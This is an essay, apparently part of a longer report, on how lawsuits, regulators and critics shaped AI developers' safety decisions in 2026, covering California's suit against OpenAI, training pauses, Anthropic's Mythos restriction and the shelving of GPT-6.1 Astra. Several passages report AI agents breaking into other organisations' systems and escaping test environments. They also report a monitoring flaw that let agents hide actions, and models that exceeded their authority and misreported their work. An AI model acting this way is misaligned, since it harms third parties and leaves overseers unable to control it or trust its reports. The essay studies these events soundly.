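California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, becoming the first state to sue the company over its agents' cyberattacks. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Attorney General Rob Bonta objects to OpenAI's safety promises and alleges that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The incidents he cites include access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

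Bonta also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI can reply that it has to test dangerous models to learn how dangerous they are, and that this is why it switched off their filters. The state will probably have to show that the company could have learned as much in a more secure environment.

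The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to develop and test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, return money or property it obtained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Having to surrender profits could affect a release decision more than a fixed fine, because the amount grows with the company's gain. The developer in the decision rule expects to lose $20 million in an accident and gain $100 million from the launch. If a court might take the whole gain, the developer will hold the model back once it sees more than an 80% chance of losing it. Few companies would consider a court defeat that likely. The state would also have to show which profits came from the misconduct.

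An order on testing could do more because it would apply before a launch, but a judge would have to decide what "safely" means. In September Florida made a more specific request in its own lawsuit against OpenAI, asking the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Since nobody knows how to ensure this, such an order could in effect ban OpenAI from developing those models at all.

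California had trouble getting evidence even with its legal powers. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In November the office said the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. It told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep sharing information, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach. The lawsuit should let California demand internal documents and question staff under oath, with a judge settling disputes over what OpenAI must provide.

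None of the allegations has been proved, and a trial could be years away, but California can ask for an interim order sooner. In May 2020 it sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft under the same competition law for treating drivers as contractors, and a San Francisco judge ordered them to stop about three months later. An appeal court put the order on hold, and voters exempted the companies before the order took effect. Even a fast and successful request can therefore take about as long as the gap between two major AI releases, and an appeal can delay the order further.

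Private critics face a harder task in court. In November several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models. The nonprofits quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, so they don't have to establish that the concern deserves to be taken seriously. But private plaintiffs under California's competition law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which is hard to do when they are warning about a future catastrophe. The attorney general doesn't have to meet this requirement.

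### Bargaining over OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta had more influence over OpenAI a year earlier, when he did not have to prove wrongdoing. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed to restructure to attract more investment. Its founding documents irrevocably dedicated its assets to a charitable purpose, and California's attorney general is responsible for protecting such assets. In December 2024 his office cited both points in a letter asking OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

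Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, also had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. In May 2025, after talks with both offices and with nonprofit groups, OpenAI dropped its plan to let the for-profit business take control from the nonprofit, then sought approval for a different arrangement. The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that in September the two attorneys general warned the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT and told it that its charitable mission required safe deployment.

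The attorneys general allowed OpenAI's new structure in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit kept control of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee gained explicit authority to halt a model's release even if the company's danger thresholds would allow it. No embedded evaluator or auditor has obtained comparable authority. The attorneys general could ask for this because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, much as a drug company needs the FDA's to sell a new drug.

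The committee's members, who belong to OpenAI's own board, still have to use that authority. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta to revisit the agreement, arguing that it did not adequately protect the charitable mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). But once OpenAI had its new structure, the attorneys general could no longer withhold something it urgently needed. They had this leverage only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Google, Meta and xAI had not, so the same officials could not have demanded a similar committee from them.

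## Separating outside influence from the developer's own reasons

The attorneys general who let OpenAI restructure put their conditions in writing, so anyone can see what they obtained. Developers that change course after criticism rarely leave such a record, so critics are tempted to take credit for the change and companies are tempted to say they had already planned it.

### Why the order of events proves little

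Suppose a developer postpones a launch a week after researchers publish a damning report. The report may have persuaded the developer to wait. But the developer's own tests may already have found the same fault, or one of its agents may have just broken into another organization's network. The developer may lack the computing power to serve a new model to millions of people, or may not want to undercut a product it launched last month. It may also expect a law that would soon force the delay anyway. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the people who made the decision may disagree about which was decisive.

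Suppose that 60 of 100 criticised companies fix a fault within six months, and that 40 of 100 similar companies fix it in the same period without being criticised. About 40 of the 60 would have fixed it anyway, so criticism accounts for about 20 of the 60 fixes, or a third. We can't tell from these figures which 20 they were. The calculation also omits the benefit when criticism leads a company to fix the fault in the first month instead of the fifth, which spares users four months of it.

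Real influence is just as easy to miss. If a tester finds a flaw and the developer repairs it before launch, the public sees only a model without the flaw. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had strengthened its monitoring by measuring it against universal jailbreaks (ways around safeguards that work for many kinds of request) found by AISI. Without that disclosure, users could not have known about AISI's part in the change.

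Outsiders also influence companies through employees. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a commentator who credits the three with central roles in "Pacing the Frontier", the METR and Redwood investigation, and efforts to agree on a monitoring standard across companies. When an employee like that brings an outsider's idea to a meeting, executives hear it from a colleague and may later sincerely remember it as the company's own.

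### Evidence that would help

The most useful record is a dated recommendation with the developer's reply, like the ones OpenAI reported for gpt-oss. Even this can overstate outside influence, because a company may accept mainly the recommendations it already planned to carry out. A reply is more informative if the developer also states when its staff first considered the idea.

Researchers can also compare criticised companies with uncriticised ones, as *Actionable Auditing* did, to avoid mistaking an industry trend for the effect of criticism. But this comparison can underestimate the critics' influence if a rival reads the criticism and quietly fixes the same fault in its own product.

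Internal records can show what staff knew and proposed before the criticism arrived. But people who expect a lawsuit choose their words carefully, so the records aren't neutral, and outsiders may see only part of them. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from its review of the company's safety systems.

Commitments made before the results are known are harder to shape afterwards, so if a company publishes a danger threshold and then delays a model that crosses it, its claim to have followed its own rule is believable. For Astra, OpenAI also described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before internal use. But outsiders may have helped create such rules. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting safety frameworks of this kind in 2023. Earlier critics may therefore deserve some of the credit for a delay even when a threshold shows that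 current critics did not cause it.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that only Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies, got access. Anthropic's reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted the consortium to strengthen existing software first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic still published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also offered the model to approved organisations, and called the approach "deliberately cautious" in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated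 Research Preview)* (2026).

None of these accounts credits an outside critic with the decision. The main rival explanation is a shortage of computing power. Large new models are expensive to run, and a company that can't serve everyone has to choose its customers. Anthropic may also have seen some commercial value in the restriction, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is an effective way to advertise its abilities.

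Anthropic's later releases partly test whether a shortage of computing power explains its restrictions on Mythos. In April it said its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", as quoted by WaveSpeed. In June it offered Fable 5 to everyone but restricted Mythos 5, the other version of the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small set of vetted organisations. If computing power had been the only problem, Anthropic would have had little reason to keep restricting Mythos once it could serve Fable to the public. Its stated concern about hacking fits this history better, although a shortage in April could have made caution an easier choice.

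### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its training after the Hugging Face breach and again in September. On 20 July, a day before it disclosed its agents' role in the attack, it shut down a service it used to run code in training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. So the first stop came before anyone could criticise OpenAI for the attack.

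OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company named no outside critic and gave two reasons: the breach, and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest danger level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's handling of an earlier problem gives some reason to think that outside consequences mattered. OpenAI says its agents had caused an outage on its internal systems by 4 July. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked one of the agents' routes and removed exposed credentials, and the evaluations resumed. After the agents harmed another company, OpenAI stopped for much longer. It may have feared the publicity and the legal risk, or its staff may not have understood in early July how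 serious the agents' behaviour was.

Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several leading developers were under scrutiny that summer because their models had escaped from test environments, so general criticism of the industry can't explain why OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not. The breach and Astra's abilities explain it better. OpenAI also had a practical reason to stop, because its agents had compromised the systems it used for training.

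Expected government action is harder to rule out. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But officials had forced Fable 5 offline two months earlier, and OpenAI could have wanted to avoid the same treatment even if no one had threatened it.

One outside influence was not public at the time. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring while the company was extending it, but did not report publicly until 22 October. To an observer in August, OpenAI would have seemed to be improving its monitoring without outside help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one flaw the reviewers found, which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told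 the reviewers it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The review can't have caused the first shutdown, because it began afterward.

The September pause followed a new incident on 20 September, when a research model in training got limited access to the internet. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. If that count is right, OpenAI paused about five days before outsiders could object to the incident.

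In August, OpenAI had written that staff were expected to pause the activity after a highest-priority alert unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Two and a half hours is much longer, although this alert may have had a lower priority. Outsiders can ask about the difference only because OpenAI published the rule before the incident.

### Pausing training and holding back a release

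A training pause and a release decision can easily look like the same concession, but they affect different models.

| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | General sale | Use by selected organisations |
| OpenAI's pause after the July breach | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs, and preparations to launch Astra |
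| OpenAI's pause from about 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models inside the company | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, and the launch of GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | The launch planned for October | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted the large run. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Sol and Luna in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The second pause came that same week. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not keep the finished version from customers. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's release, but it did so to strengthen and test its protections.

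A pause in training can still make people safer, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out during internal tests, not while customers were using them. But critics who want a particular model kept off the market don't achieve that when its developer stops training the next one. The company may also make up the lost time later by using more computing power or shortening its tests.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

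OpenAI attributed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to its own tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks but more likely to exceed its authority and misreport what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, as quoted by Bell in *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'*.

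No published evidence connects OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra release to an outside critic. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI had found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning and then took it anyway. But OpenAI had its own evidence of the problem by then. In July, it had described a persistent internal model that looked for ways to act outside its test environment, where earlier models would have stopped.

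Commercial reasons may also have contributed to the decision, alongside the tests. Business customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so the fault was also a product defect. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within the previous month, so it had less to gain from another model in October. But it announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, which was awkward for a company that wanted to appear ahead of its rivals.

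Outsiders can use the replacement to check whether OpenAI kept to its bar. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a day after California sued it and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which the shelved GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness it had rejected in September. Outsiders could have told which if OpenAI had published a numerical threshold before testing either model.

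### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as Axios noted in August. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

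Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. The careful developer would lose customers and influence, and the least careful developers would determine how fast AI is developed.

This argument is serious, but critics have good replies to it. Every developer can make it, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Each company also largely judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and outsiders who can't see its rivals' unreleased models can hardly dispute its answer. The change also removed a commitment, made before the results were known, that critics could have used to judge Anthropic's later decisions.

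The companies' actions later in the year don't fit the argument very well either. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after the change, without waiting for rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused alone in the summer and launched a leading model soon afterwards. These were limited steps, though, and a company that can manage a two-week pause may not be able to manage a six-month one.

### Do releases just move to rivals?

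If critics persuade only the most responsive developer to hold back a model, its customers may buy a more dangerous one from a competitor.

How much this matters depends on how many customers leave and where they go. Suppose one developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident over a year, a rival's model has a 2% chance at the same level of use, and risk rises in proportion to use. If the first developer delays its release and half its customers move to the rival, they add one percentage point of risk there, which cancels the reduction from the delay. If fewer than half move, the total risk falls. If the two models are equally dangerous, the delay reduces the total risk as long as some customers wait.

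The argument is weaker for accidents during internal testing, since no customer moves to a rival when a developer secures its own test systems. It is stronger when critics concentrate on the companies that disclose the most, because a developer that publishes an outsider's advice against deployment, as Anthropic did with Apollo's, gives critics more to quote. Critics can reduce this imbalance by judging rivals by the same tests and treating missing results as a fault.

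Shared rules address the problem more directly. In the earlier decision rule, the developer gains $100 million by releasing now and expects to lose $20 million from an accident, so waiting costs it $80 million. Suppose $70 million of the gain is business it would otherwise lose to rivals. If every developer has to wait, it keeps that business, and waiting costs it only $10 million. It then has much less reason to lobby against a shared rule. But it might still gain $100 million by breaking the rule alone, so the expected penalty has to exceed $80 million to deter it.

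Companies can't always arrange this among themselves, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on when to launch their products. A government's rule may not reach foreign developers, but it can still remove part of the disadvantage. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, an expense that a less careful rival can avoid. OpenAI has since called for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation.

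Developers can also use the need for shared rules as a reason to wait. When the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, the company replied that this "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Critics can test such a reply by asking what the company will do, and by what date, before its rivals agree.
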